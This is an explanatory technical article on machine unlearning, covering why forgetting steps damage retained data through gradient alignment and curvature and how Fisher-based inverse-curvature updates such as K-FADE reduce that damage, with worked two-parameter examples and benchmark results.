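# Gradient alignment between forget and retain data in machine unlearning, and whether modular representations reduce it

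## What unlearning tries to do and how success is judged

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a trained neural network can hold traces of that data. Developers may also want to remove copyrighted text, mislabelled or outdated examples, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that these uses call for different definitions of forgetting, so the same result can be a success for one use and a failure for another.

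In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, for example, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small language models on English Wikipedia and then tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Each model had 254 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, consisted of the articles that a topic classifier had labelled as biology, about 3.7 percent of the training text. The *retain set*, the data whose influence should stay, covered culture, history, geography and the sciences far from biology. Medicine, chemistry and earth science fall between the two, and Wybitul and colleagues used them only to measure damage from unlearning.

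The usual standard for a perfect result is the *retrained model*, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, formally require the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from the one that the same training algorithm would have produced without the forget set. Retraining is therefore the obvious way to unlearn, but it is slow. When Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted part of one class from an image classifier, retraining took about 26 minutes, while the quickest approximate method took under two seconds. Retraining a large language model after every unlearning request is infeasible.

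Kurmanji and colleagues report two objections to this standard from earlier work. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can lead to almost the same weights, so arriving at a particular set of weights proves little. Retraining with different settings also gives different models, so there is no single target. In practice, most researchers compare behaviour rather than weights. It can also be unclear where the forget set ends. An article on a disease contains biology whatever its label, so a model trained without the articles labelled "biology" has still seen some biology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who ran the original Wikipedia experiment, trained two comparison models on filtered data. They removed only the biology articles for one model, and also removed the medicine, chemistry and environment articles for the other.

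### Loss, gradient and cosine similarity

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on some data. Classifiers and language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word is about 0.1, and if the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

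The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if one increased that parameter slightly. Together they form an arrow in the space of all parameters, and the arrow points in the direction in which the loss climbs most steeply. Ordinary training, called gradient descent, repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the arrow:

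$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate).

The *forget gradient* $g_f$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, $L_f$, and the *retain gradient* $g_r$ is the gradient of the same loss on the retain set, $L_r$. Both terms keep this meaning even when an unlearning method uses gradient ascent on one of the losses.

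To compare two gradients, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is their *dot product*. It is positive when the arrows point broadly the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It also grows with the length of the arrows. Dividing by both lengths leaves only the direction, and the result is the *cosine similarity*:

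$$\cos(g_f, g_r) = \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\| \, \|g_r\|}$$

*Gradient alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The gradients (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a dot product of 0, so their cosine is 0. The arithmetic is the same for a real network, where each gradient has millions or billions of entries.

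### Ways to unlearn

The simplest method is *gradient ascent*. It reverses the sign of the training step and moves the parameters uphill on the forget loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, g_f$$

Gradient ascent on the forget set is meant to roughly undo what descent on the same data contributed to the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that when ascent is used alone on a language model, forgetting improves for a short time, then the model's general performance drops to zero and its answers turn to gibberish. They trace this collapse to the lack of a stopping point. In ordinary training the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve, but in ascent it need not shrink. For a simple classifier, they show that once the probability of the right answer is close to zero, the gradient keeps a constant size, so each step moves the parameters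 about as far as the one before.

*Random labelling* replaces the correct answers in the forget set with random ones and then trains the model as usual. The model ends up close to guessing at random on those examples, whereas gradient ascent would keep pushing it away from the right answer.

Either method can be combined with *ordinary training on retained data*. With gradient ascent, the combined objective to minimise is

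$$-L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight retention gets. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, describe the common practice for language models: each step draws one sample from the forget set and one from the retain set, and moves up on the first and down on the second. Some versions replace the retain loss with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on retained data. One can also leave out the forgetting step, fine-tune on the retain set only, and hope that the rest fades. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tried this on image classifiers that were supposed to forget 100 pictures. The error on those pictures stayed at 0.0 percent.

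Most other methods in the experiments on gradient alignment and modularity are elaborations of these.

| Method | What it does | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget data and to agree with it on retained data, in alternating rounds | Kurmanji and colleagues |
| Fisher forgetting | Adds random noise to the weights, with more noise on those that matter little for retained data | Golatkar and colleagues |
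| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Works like gradient ascent, except that the push on an example fades once the model has stopped predicting it | Zhang and colleagues |
| SimNPO | A later relative of NPO that likewise penalises the response the model first learned | Zhou and colleagues |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Steers the network's internal activations on forget data towards random directions and holds those on retained data in place | Wybitul and colleagues |
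| Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) | Gives most weight to the words that the model predicts confidently, and trains on retained data at the same time | Wybitul and colleagues |
| Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) | Trains on retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights | Wybitul and colleagues |

### Scores and benchmarks

The basic scores for classifiers are three accuracies, each the share of examples the model gets right. *Forget accuracy* is measured on the forget set, *retain accuracy* on the retain set, and *test accuracy* on new examples from neither set. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, and Dolgova and Stich call forget accuracy "unlearning accuracy". This name is easy to misread, because a high value means the model still recognises what it was supposed to forget.

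Language-model experiments often report losses. Wybitul and colleagues measured how much the loss rose on forget data and on retained data from each model's own starting point, then compared models at the same rise in forget loss. A mild method will nearly always raise the loss on retained data less than an aggressive one, so the comparison is informative about the model or the method only when both runs have forgotten the same amount.

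*Extraction strength* measures how easily memorised text can be extracted from a language model. Good unlearning leaves it low on the forget set and high on the retain set. In the language model that Liang and Li fine-tuned, it was roughly 0.6 to 0.66 on both sets before unlearning.

Three benchmarks for language models recur:

- TOFU consists of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. A model first learns all 200 and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them.
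- MUSE scores a model on how much of the forget set it can still reproduce, on its output for retained text, and on whether it leaks signs of what it was trained on.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge. Zhou and colleagues used its cybersecurity part and checked general knowledge with a separate exam, MMLU.

### Why the lowest forget score is not always the target

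When unlearning is judged against a retrained model, the lowest possible forget accuracy is often the wrong goal. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from each of two image datasets and retrained without them. The retrained networks misclassified only 15.3 percent of the removed images in one dataset and 19.3 percent in the other, because they had trained on many other images of the same class. When the researchers removed a whole class, the retrained networks misclassified all of its images, because nothing in the remaining data carried that label.

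Dolgova and Stich removed half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A model retrained without them still recognised 47.4 percent of the deleted couches, and it scored 49.6 percent on couches from the test set, which no model had trained on. The two figures match to within the noise of the experiment, which is what forgetting the deleted pictures ought to mean. Fine-tuning on the retain set left forget accuracy at 79.0 percent, while one variant of Dolgova and Stich's own method lowered it to 15.9 percent. That variant is far better if the lowest forget accuracy is best, but both methods missed the retrained model's accuracy by about 32 points.

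How much an overshoot matters depends on the purpose. Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error when the forget set holds biased labels that the model should never reproduce. For privacy, they want an error only as high as a retrained model's, because of the *membership inference attack*, in which someone with access to a model tries to determine whether a given example was in its training data. If a model does conspicuously badly on one person's records, an attacker can infer that it was once trained on them. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect and saw signs of it with random labels, which left the network's confidence on the forgotten images clustered around chance level, quite unlike the confidence of a network that had never seen those images.

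The retrained model is rarely available for comparison. Kurmanji and colleagues instead hold back some examples of the same kind as the forget set. They run SCRUB to the end, measure the error on the held-back examples, and then return to the saved version of the model whose forget error is closest to that figure. Wybitul and colleagues, working with Wikipedia, were able to train a comparison model without biology articles at small scale. They stopped unlearning soon after the biology loss passed that model's, reasoning that any further rise would reflect general degradation. Liang and Li count lower forget accuracy as better throughout, although they deleted only part of two image classes. A retrained model would still get many of those deleted images right, so a lower figure in their results may mean either better unlearning or unlearning that went too far.

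A model can also get a good forget score while retaining the knowledge. When Xu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open language model, forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 60.3 percent, but brief fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to 76.9 percent. Some recovery proves little, because any model learns from the data it is given, so the unlearned model should be compared with one that never had the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for biology. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, so RMU had evidently left much of the biology in place.

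Unlearning can also reduce performance on data it should have left alone, which is called *collateral damage*. In the same Yi-6B run, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 to 50.9 percent, a loss of almost 15 points, compared with 19 on the forget set. Adding ordinary training on retained data kept retain accuracy at 63.5 percent but weakened forgetting, as forget accuracy fell only to 68.5 percent. Plain gradient ascent computes its updates from the forget set alone, which leaves open why those updates also damage performance on retained data.

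## How one forgetting step changes the loss on retained data

A forgetting step can damage performance on retained data because it moves parameters that the model also uses for that data. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$L_r(\theta + \Delta) - L_r(\theta) \approx g_r \cdot \Delta$$

The dot product adds up each parameter's effect on the retain loss. This is a *first-order* approximation because it treats the loss as linear over the step.

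A gradient-ascent step moves the parameters by $\Delta = \eta g_f$, so the two losses change by

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta \, (g_r \cdot g_f), \qquad \Delta L_f \approx \eta \, \|g_f\|^2$$

A forgetting step raises the forget loss whenever the forget gradient is not zero, but its effect on the retain loss depends on the sign of the dot product between the forget and retain gradients. If the dot product is positive, the step also makes the retained data harder to predict, which is collateral damage. If it is zero, the retain loss does not change to first order. If it is negative, the step improves the model on retained data.

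If the forget gradient is $g_f = (3, 4)$ and the retain gradient is $g_r = (4, 3)$, their cosine is 0.96. A forgetting step of size 0.01 moves the parameters by (0.03, 0.04). This raises the forget loss by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the retain loss by almost as much, 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. With $g_r = (-4, 3)$, the retain loss does not change, because the two parameters contribute −0.12 and +0.12. With $g_r = (-4, -3)$, the retain loss falls by 0.24.

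The average loss on the retain set can stay the same while the loss on individual examples changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged to first order only if it is orthogonal to all of their gradients. For example, suppose two retained examples have gradients (4, 3) and (−12, 3), which average to (−4, 3). An update of (0.03, 0.04) is orthogonal to this average, so the average loss doesn't change to first order, but the loss rises by 0.24 on the first example and falls by 0.24 on the second.

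The approximation is good when the step is short and the loss does not curve sharply. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a step along an example's own gradient, the error is at most $\eta\lambda/2$ times the first-order change, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The paper cites measurements that typically put $\lambda$ below 200 for networks on standard image datasets, which keeps the error under 1 percent at its learning rate of 0.0001. The bound is less reassuring for the retain loss, because the first-order change there may be close to zero, in which case the damage depends mainly on curvature.

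### "Aligned" and "conflicting" gradients

Papers on unlearning use opposite terms for the harmful case. Chen and colleagues differentiate the ordinary training loss on both sets and call the gradients "aligned" when their dot product is positive. In their account, alignment makes unlearning harder. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, use the same sign convention but call such gradients "positively coupled". Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, instead use a forgetting loss that the algorithm minimises. For them, alignment is desirable because one descent step serves both goals, and a negative dot product is a conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, also call a negative dot product a gradient conflict.

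Under gradient ascent, only a minus sign separates the two vocabularies. Ascent on $L_f$ is the same thing as descent on $-L_f$, and the gradient of $-L_f$ is $-g_f$. Its dot product with the retain gradient is

$$(-g_f) \cdot g_r = -(g_f \cdot g_r)$$

In the example, the dot product is +24 between the forget and retain gradients, and −24 between the gradients of the forgetting and retaining objectives. Both numbers describe the same step and the same rise in retain loss. More alignment between the two objectives in one paper may therefore be the same improvement as less alignment between the training gradients in another.

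Conflict between the unlearning and retain gradients corresponds exactly to positive gradient alignment for gradient ascent, but more loosely for other methods. Li and colleagues use a relative of NPO, whose gradient on each example is that example's $-g_f$ times a positive weight. These weights can change the direction of the average gradient over the forget set. Random labelling trains the model towards new answers, and its gradient is not in general a multiple of $-g_f$, so a conflict measured during it need not correspond to positive gradient alignment.

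### Cosine and magnitude

Written out in lengths and angles, the first-order damage from an ascent step is

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta \, \|g_f\| \, \|g_r\| \cos(g_f, g_r)$$

Cai and colleagues split the increase in retain loss the same way for a step of any fixed length along the forget gradient. It is the product of the step length, the length of the retain gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients. The retain loss can therefore rise by very different amounts at the same cosine. If $g_r$ shrinks from (4, 3) to (0.04, 0.03), the cosine is still 0.96, but the retain loss rises by 0.0024 instead of 0.24.

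A larger step size increases both damage and forgetting, so it helps to measure the damage per unit of forgetting. This ratio is $(\|g_r\|/\|g_f\|)\cos(g_f, g_r)$, which is 0.96 for the longer retain gradient and 0.0096 for the shorter one. A model that fits its retained data closely has a short retain gradient, so the first forgetting step may do little first-order harm even at a high cosine. Adam, which most language-model training uses, rescales the step for each parameter, so the loss changes must be calculated from the actual update instead of $\eta g_f$.

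Chen and colleagues use the dot product to measure how hard an unlearning problem is, provided the gradient lengths stay fixed. They ask how little a step of limited length can raise the retain loss while raising the forget loss by a required amount. At fixed gradient lengths, this minimum never falls as the dot product grows, and beyond a threshold every step that meets the requirement also raises the retain loss. In the two-parameter example, the ascent step has length 0.05 and raises the forget loss by 0.25. No step of that length can raise the forget loss by more than 0.07 without also raising the retain loss.

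Chen and colleagues tested the measure on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The forget set ranged from examples of a single class, with none of that class left in the retain set, to a random sample of all classes. They clipped both gradients to a maximum length of 1, which removed most of the differences in size because the raw gradients were usually longer. The estimated dot product rose almost in proportion to the share of randomly chosen examples, with a correlation of about 0.99. As it rose, their own algorithm and the older methods did worse at both forgetting and retention. Cai and colleagues found a similar order, with a low cosine when they removed a whole class and a high cosine when they removed a random tenth of the data or authors from TOFU. Because Chen and colleagues varied the similarity of the data rather than the alignment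 alone, their result is stronger evidence that alignment tracks difficulty than that it causes it.

### From overlapping features to overlapping gradients

A linear model makes it possible to see where the overlap comes from. Its prediction for an input with feature vector $x$ is $x \cdot \theta$, and its squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x \cdot \theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer. The difference $e = x \cdot \theta - y$ is the *residual*, and the gradient of the loss is $e\,x$, the residual times the features. For one forgotten point and one retained point, this gives

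$$g_r \cdot g_f = e_r \, e_f \, (x_r \cdot x_f)$$

Orthogonal feature vectors give orthogonal gradients, whatever the residuals. When the features overlap, the size and sign of the gradients' inner product depend on the residuals. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) arise, for instance, when the points have those feature vectors and the model predicts 1 too high on both. The ascent step then raises the residual to 1.25 on the forget point and 1.24 on the retained point. If the model had predicted 1 too low on the retained point, the same step would have moved that residual from −1 to −0.76 and lowered the retained loss.

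This improvement does not last. Dolgova and Stich show that under repeated ascent steps in linear regression, the residual on the forgotten point grows by a constant factor each step. The residual on any other point shifts by an amount proportional to that growing residual and to the feature overlap. In the example, the factor is 1.25. The retained point's residual, which began at −1, is close to zero after three steps but about 7 after ten. A retained point that the model fits perfectly has zero residual and therefore zero gradient, so it suffers no first-order damage, but its prediction moves just as far as the others.

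Deep networks have no fixed features, but a similar product appears in each fully connected layer. For one forget input and one retained input, the dot product of the loss gradients with respect to the layer's weights equals the dot product of the activations entering the layer times the dot product of the error signals at its output. If the two inputs activate entirely different units feeding the layer, their gradients in that layer are therefore orthogonal.

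### Why adding retain training does not cancel the harm

Under the combined objective $-L_f + \alpha L_r$, which adds a descent step on retained data, the parameters move by $\eta(g_f - \alpha g_r)$, and the losses change by

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta \, (g_r \cdot g_f - \alpha \|g_r\|^2), \qquad \Delta L_f \approx \eta \, (\|g_f\|^2 - \alpha \, g_r \cdot g_f)$$

The added term always pushes the retain loss down, and it also pushes the forget loss down when the dot product is positive. The table shows the two-parameter example with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$.

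| Retain gradient | Step | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Ascent only | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| (4, 3) | Ascent with retain training | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| (−4, 3) | Ascent only | +0.25 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | Ascent with retain training | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Training on retain data doesn't reduce forgetting if the forget and retain gradients are orthogonal, but at a cosine similarity of 0.96 it removes both the damage to retained data and nearly all of the forgetting, because the two loss terms counteract each other along the direction their gradients share. Patel and Qiu describe the same problem, in which the retain loss may cause the model to relearn what the forget loss has just removed. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a version of this problem for single directions within a weight matrix. If the two gradients strongly conflict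 along such a direction, any update along it that improves one objective worsens the other.

Some methods remove the part of the forget gradient that it shares with the retain gradient from the forgetting update. Only the remaining part then contributes to forgetting, so each step produces less of it. More steps can make up for this, but the gradients change over a longer path, which makes the first-order formula less reliable.

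In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retained data improved both forgetting and retention when the forget set was a whole class. When three quarters of the forget set was drawn at random from the remaining data, only their own algorithm made appreciable progress on one goal without hurting the other.

Running the combined training to its end does not generally produce the retrained model either. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out where it stops for a linear model with squared loss and a penalty on large weights. They minimise the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss, so that $\rho = 0$ amounts to retraining. If the forget set is a single point, the final prediction on a retained input differs from the retrained model's prediction by

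$$\frac{\rho \, k_{rf} / n}{1 - \rho \, k_{ff} / n} \; e_f$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $e_f$ is the retrained model's residual on the forgotten point. The number $k_{rf}$ measures the overlap between the features of the retained and the forgotten point, and $k_{ff}$ is the forgotten point's overlap with itself. Both give less weight to directions that the retained data already constrain. The gap disappears if $k_{rf}$ is zero or if the retrained model predicts the forgotten point exactly. Otherwise any amount of ascent leaves an error on the retained input, and the error grows without limit as $\rho k_{ff}/n$ approaches 1. Ascent rewards the model for wrong predictions on the forget data, whereas retraining only drops those data from the objective.

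A forgetting step can even move a weight in the opposite direction from retraining. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) analyses a logistic-regression model in which some forgotten and retained examples rely on the same feature. For certain sizes of forget set, descent-ascent moves the weight on that feature away from its retrained value from the first step, so stopping early does not help. Suppose that 53 of 110 training examples use a feature that points to the right answer, and that 3 of those 53 are among the 10 examples to forget. Deleting the 10 examples raises the feature's share of the data from 48 to 50 percent, and by the paper's formulas the retrained model gives it slightly more weight. Descent-ascent lowers the weight, because it penalises the model for getting those three examples right.

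Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. In most runs, gradient ascent either barely changed the model or severely damaged it, with or without descent steps on retained data. On one forget set, some runs with descent steps improved forgetting without severely damaging the model, but they needed about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data. The researchers attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. They also found the results extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the stopping point, so shared gradient directions may not account for all the damage.

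## Why curvature matters when the retain gradient is near zero

Training drives the retain gradient towards zero, and at zero the first-order formula predicts no damage at all. Suppose a model has converged completely on the forget and retain data together, and the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the examples. The two gradients then cancel in the combined loss, which means

$$g_r = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, g_f$$

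If training reaches a point where the gradient over all the data is zero, the forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. When the forget set is a tenth of the data, the retain gradient is one ninth as long as the forget gradient. The first forgetting step should then slightly improve the model on retained data. Real training rarely reaches such a point, but a well-trained model does have a small mean retain gradient, and unlearning still damages such models. *Curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move, can explain why.

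The *Hessian* $H_r$, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Adding it to the formula for an ascent step gives

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta \, (g_r \cdot g_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, g_f^\top H_r \, g_f$$

The second term is half the squared step length times the curvature of the retain loss along the forget gradient. For example, suppose a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, has retain loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$ and starts at the minimum, $a = b = 0$. A step of 0.1 along $a$ raises the retain loss by 0.5, while a step of the same length along $b$ raises it by only 0.005. The retain gradient is zero at the start, so it can't be used to predict which step will do more harm.

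Doubling the step quadruples this damage to the retain loss, while the increase in forget loss only doubles to first order. Dividing the step into smaller ones doesn't help, because ten steps of 0.01 along $a$ end at the same point as one step of 0.1. Near a minimum of the retain loss, each further unit of forgetting therefore does more harm than the last, so a method that looks harmless after light unlearning may cause damage when unlearning continues.

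### Alignment appears once forgetting starts

After one ascent step from the minimum, the retain gradient is approximately $\eta H_r g_f$ instead of zero. Its dot product with the forget gradient is $\eta \, g_f^\top H_r g_f$, which is positive whenever the retain loss curves upwards along the forget gradient. With $g_f = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step moves the example model to (0.1, 0.1) and raises the retain loss by 0.505. The new retain gradient is (10, 0.1), whose cosine with $g_f$ is 0.71, so from the second step on, the first-order term also raises the retain loss. A researcher who measures alignment only before unlearning can therefore find none and still see a higher retain loss a few steps later.

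The cosine after the first step is also a poor measure of the damage. It is 1 whether $g_f$ lies along $a$ alone or along $b$ alone, but the damage differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases. The length of the new retain gradient reflects this difference, since it is 10 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

### Why individual retain gradients matter

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, measure damage by how much the model's predictions on retained data change. They use the KL divergence, a distance between two sets of predicted probabilities that is zero only when the two agree. Because it is at its lowest for the unchanged model, its first-order term is exactly zero, however well or badly the model fits its data. For a small update $\Delta$, what remains is

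$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, \Delta^\top G \, \Delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\left[ s \, s^\top \right]$$

Here $s$ is the loss gradient on a single retained input, with the label drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The matrix $G$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which for models trained with cross-entropy is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix in the paper's title. Inserting the ascent step $\Delta = \eta g_f$ turns the cost into

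$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, g_f^\top G \, g_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[ (g_f \cdot s)^2 \right]$$

This is half the squared step size times the average squared dot product between the forget gradient and the individual retain gradients. Positive and negative dot products cancel in the mean gradient, but their squares do not. Suppose four retained examples have the gradients (10, 1), (−10, −1), (10, −1) and (−10, 1). Their mean is zero, but their dot products with $g_f = (1, 1)$ are 11, −11, 9 and −9, whose squares average 101. With $\eta = 0.1$, the retain loss increases by 0.505, as in the earlier example, because these four gradients produce the same curvatures of 100 and 1. A method that removes only the mean retain gradient from the forgetting update does not prevent this increase.

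Drawing the labels from the model, rather than using the true labels, greatly changes the curvature estimate. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to its output score is 0.0001 under the true label. Averaged over labels drawn from the model, it is 0.0099, which is the true curvature. Nearly all of that average comes from the occasional wrong label. Using the true labels would therefore underestimate the curvature about a hundredfold on the data that the model fits best.

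The Fisher matrix can also replace $H_r$ in the expansion of the retain loss, but only as an approximation. It omits the curvature of the network's outputs, which the Hessian weights by the prediction errors. The omitted part is small when those errors are small. It can be negative, whereas the second-order change in loss computed with the Fisher matrix is never negative.

### Using inverse curvature to choose the update

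A small update proportional to $G^{-1} g_f$ raises the forget loss more than any other small update that changes the retained predictions by the same amount. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ shrinks the forgetting update in directions where the retained data are sensitive and enlarges it elsewhere. In the example, this changes (1, 1) to (0.01, 1). The table compares the two updates when both raise the forget loss by 0.2 to first order.

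| Update | Rise in retain loss | Length of new retain gradient | Cosine with forget gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.505 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Inverse curvature, (0.002, 0.198) | 0.020 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The better update does about 25 times less damage. It also leaves the two gradients perfectly aligned, because $G \, G^{-1} g_f = g_f$. If the gradients still differed in direction, a small change to the update could reduce the damage while keeping the same amount of forgetting. High alignment after unlearning can therefore mean that the algorithm has already used up the less damaging ways to forget.

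Inverse curvature cannot help when the forget gradient lies entirely in a direction to which the retain loss is sensitive. With $g_f = (1, 0)$, it changes only the length of the step, and raising the forget loss by 0.2 raises the retain loss by 2. Inverse curvature works by shifting the step toward directions in which the retain loss changes little, so the forget gradient must have a component in such a direction.

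Estimating where retraining would have ended gives much the same formula. If a model has converged on $n$ examples, removing one with gradient $g_i$ moves the minimum by about $\tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Researchers call this an *influence* estimate. For a whole forget set, the shift is about $\tfrac{p}{1-p} H_r^{-1} g_f$, which is exact for a linear model with squared loss. This estimate also sets the length of the step. The retain loss falls until the update reaches that length, because the retrained model fits the retain set best, and returns to its starting value at twice that length. Developers who want to suppress dangerous knowledge usually go much further, to where the quadratic increase in retain loss dominates. McKinney and colleagues say that they do not know how much error comes from treating a neural network as linear and fully trained,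 so they do not guarantee that the result matches retraining.

*On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of $H^{-1} g_i$ to score how much an example has shaped the model. On CIFAR-10, it reports a correlation of 0.57 between an example's curvature and its "forgettability". This number is hard to use because the paper defines forgettability so that high values should mean easy removal, then interprets high values as hard removal. The printed formula for estimating the score also contains no Hessian, and on average it returns the plain gradient.

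### What happens in large models

McKinney and colleagues based their K-FADE method on the inverse-curvature step. It estimates $G$ from retained text, computes the forget gradient, multiplies it by $G^{-1}$ and scales the result so that each step changes the retained predictions by roughly the same amount. They applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Biology accuracy fell from 64.3 to 30.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. RMU reached 30.4 percent, and ELM, a method that steers the model towards innocuous answers, reached 29.8 percent.

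Because the methods forgot nearly the same amount, the damage they did to the rest of the model can be compared fairly. On 30,000 everyday instructions not used to estimate the curvature, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. The difference was much smaller on the MMLU exam, where K-FADE scored 57.2 percent and RMU 57.5, against 58.4 for the original model. K-FADE and RMU both produced gibberish on a small group of prompts about subjects such as viruses. Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology performance, so protecting retained data better had not removed the knowledge more thoroughly.

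On TOFU, K-FADE forgot a tenth of the invented authors in a single step. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a value near 1 means the test detects no difference. K-FADE scored 0.85 and SimNPO 0.02. But K-FADE's answers about the authors it should have kept scored only 0.52 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. The kept authors' biographies share a format and many kinds of fact with those of the forgotten authors, and the curvature step evidently didn't separate the two groups well.

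The full Fisher matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion parameters. K-FADE replaces it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the activations that enter the layer and one for the error signals at its output. For a single forgotten example, K-FAC averages the squared overlap with retained examples separately for activations and error signals, then multiplies the two averages. This can underestimate damage when the same retained examples overlap in both. If half of the retained examples overlap fully in both and the other half in neither, the true average of the product is 0.5, but K-FAC gives 0.25.

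An approximation that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, so it misses interactions between parameters. Rotating the example by 45 degrees makes the curvature 100 when the two parameters move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. Each parameter on its own has a curvature of 50.5, so a diagonal method treats them the same and takes the plain ascent step. With $g_f = (1, 0)$, the full inverse would give an update with the same forgetting and about 25 times less damage. McKinney and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. Diagonal versions could reach high forget quality on TOFU, but they damaged retained behaviour much more than K-FAC did.

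All these methods also add *damping*, a constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal of the matrix before they invert it. Without damping, directions with almost no measured curvature would receive very large updates, even though those measurements are mostly noise. A large $\lambda$ reduces the method to plain gradient ascent.

### A Fisher constraint without retained data

*AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix when the developer no longer has the retained data. Its models answer questions about photographs and have learned facts about particular people. After the original training, the developer computes a Fisher matrix over everyone's data and stores it. When someone asks for deletion, AIM subtracts that person's contribution from the matrix. It then finds an alteration to the person's photographs that makes the model answer "I don't know", and updates the vision part of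 the network until the unaltered photographs produce the same internal features as the altered ones. The update is the inverse of the remaining Fisher matrix times the gradient of this feature-matching loss.

Lee and colleagues motivate the constraint by measuring gradient conflict in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gradients for forgotten and retained photographs had an average cosine of about −0.12, with more negative values in later layers. Their algorithm minimises the forgetting loss, so a negative cosine suggests that forgetting harms retained data. As with random labelling, though, this cosine is not equivalent to a gradient alignment of +0.12. When describing the measurement, they also don't specify which loss produced the retain gradients.

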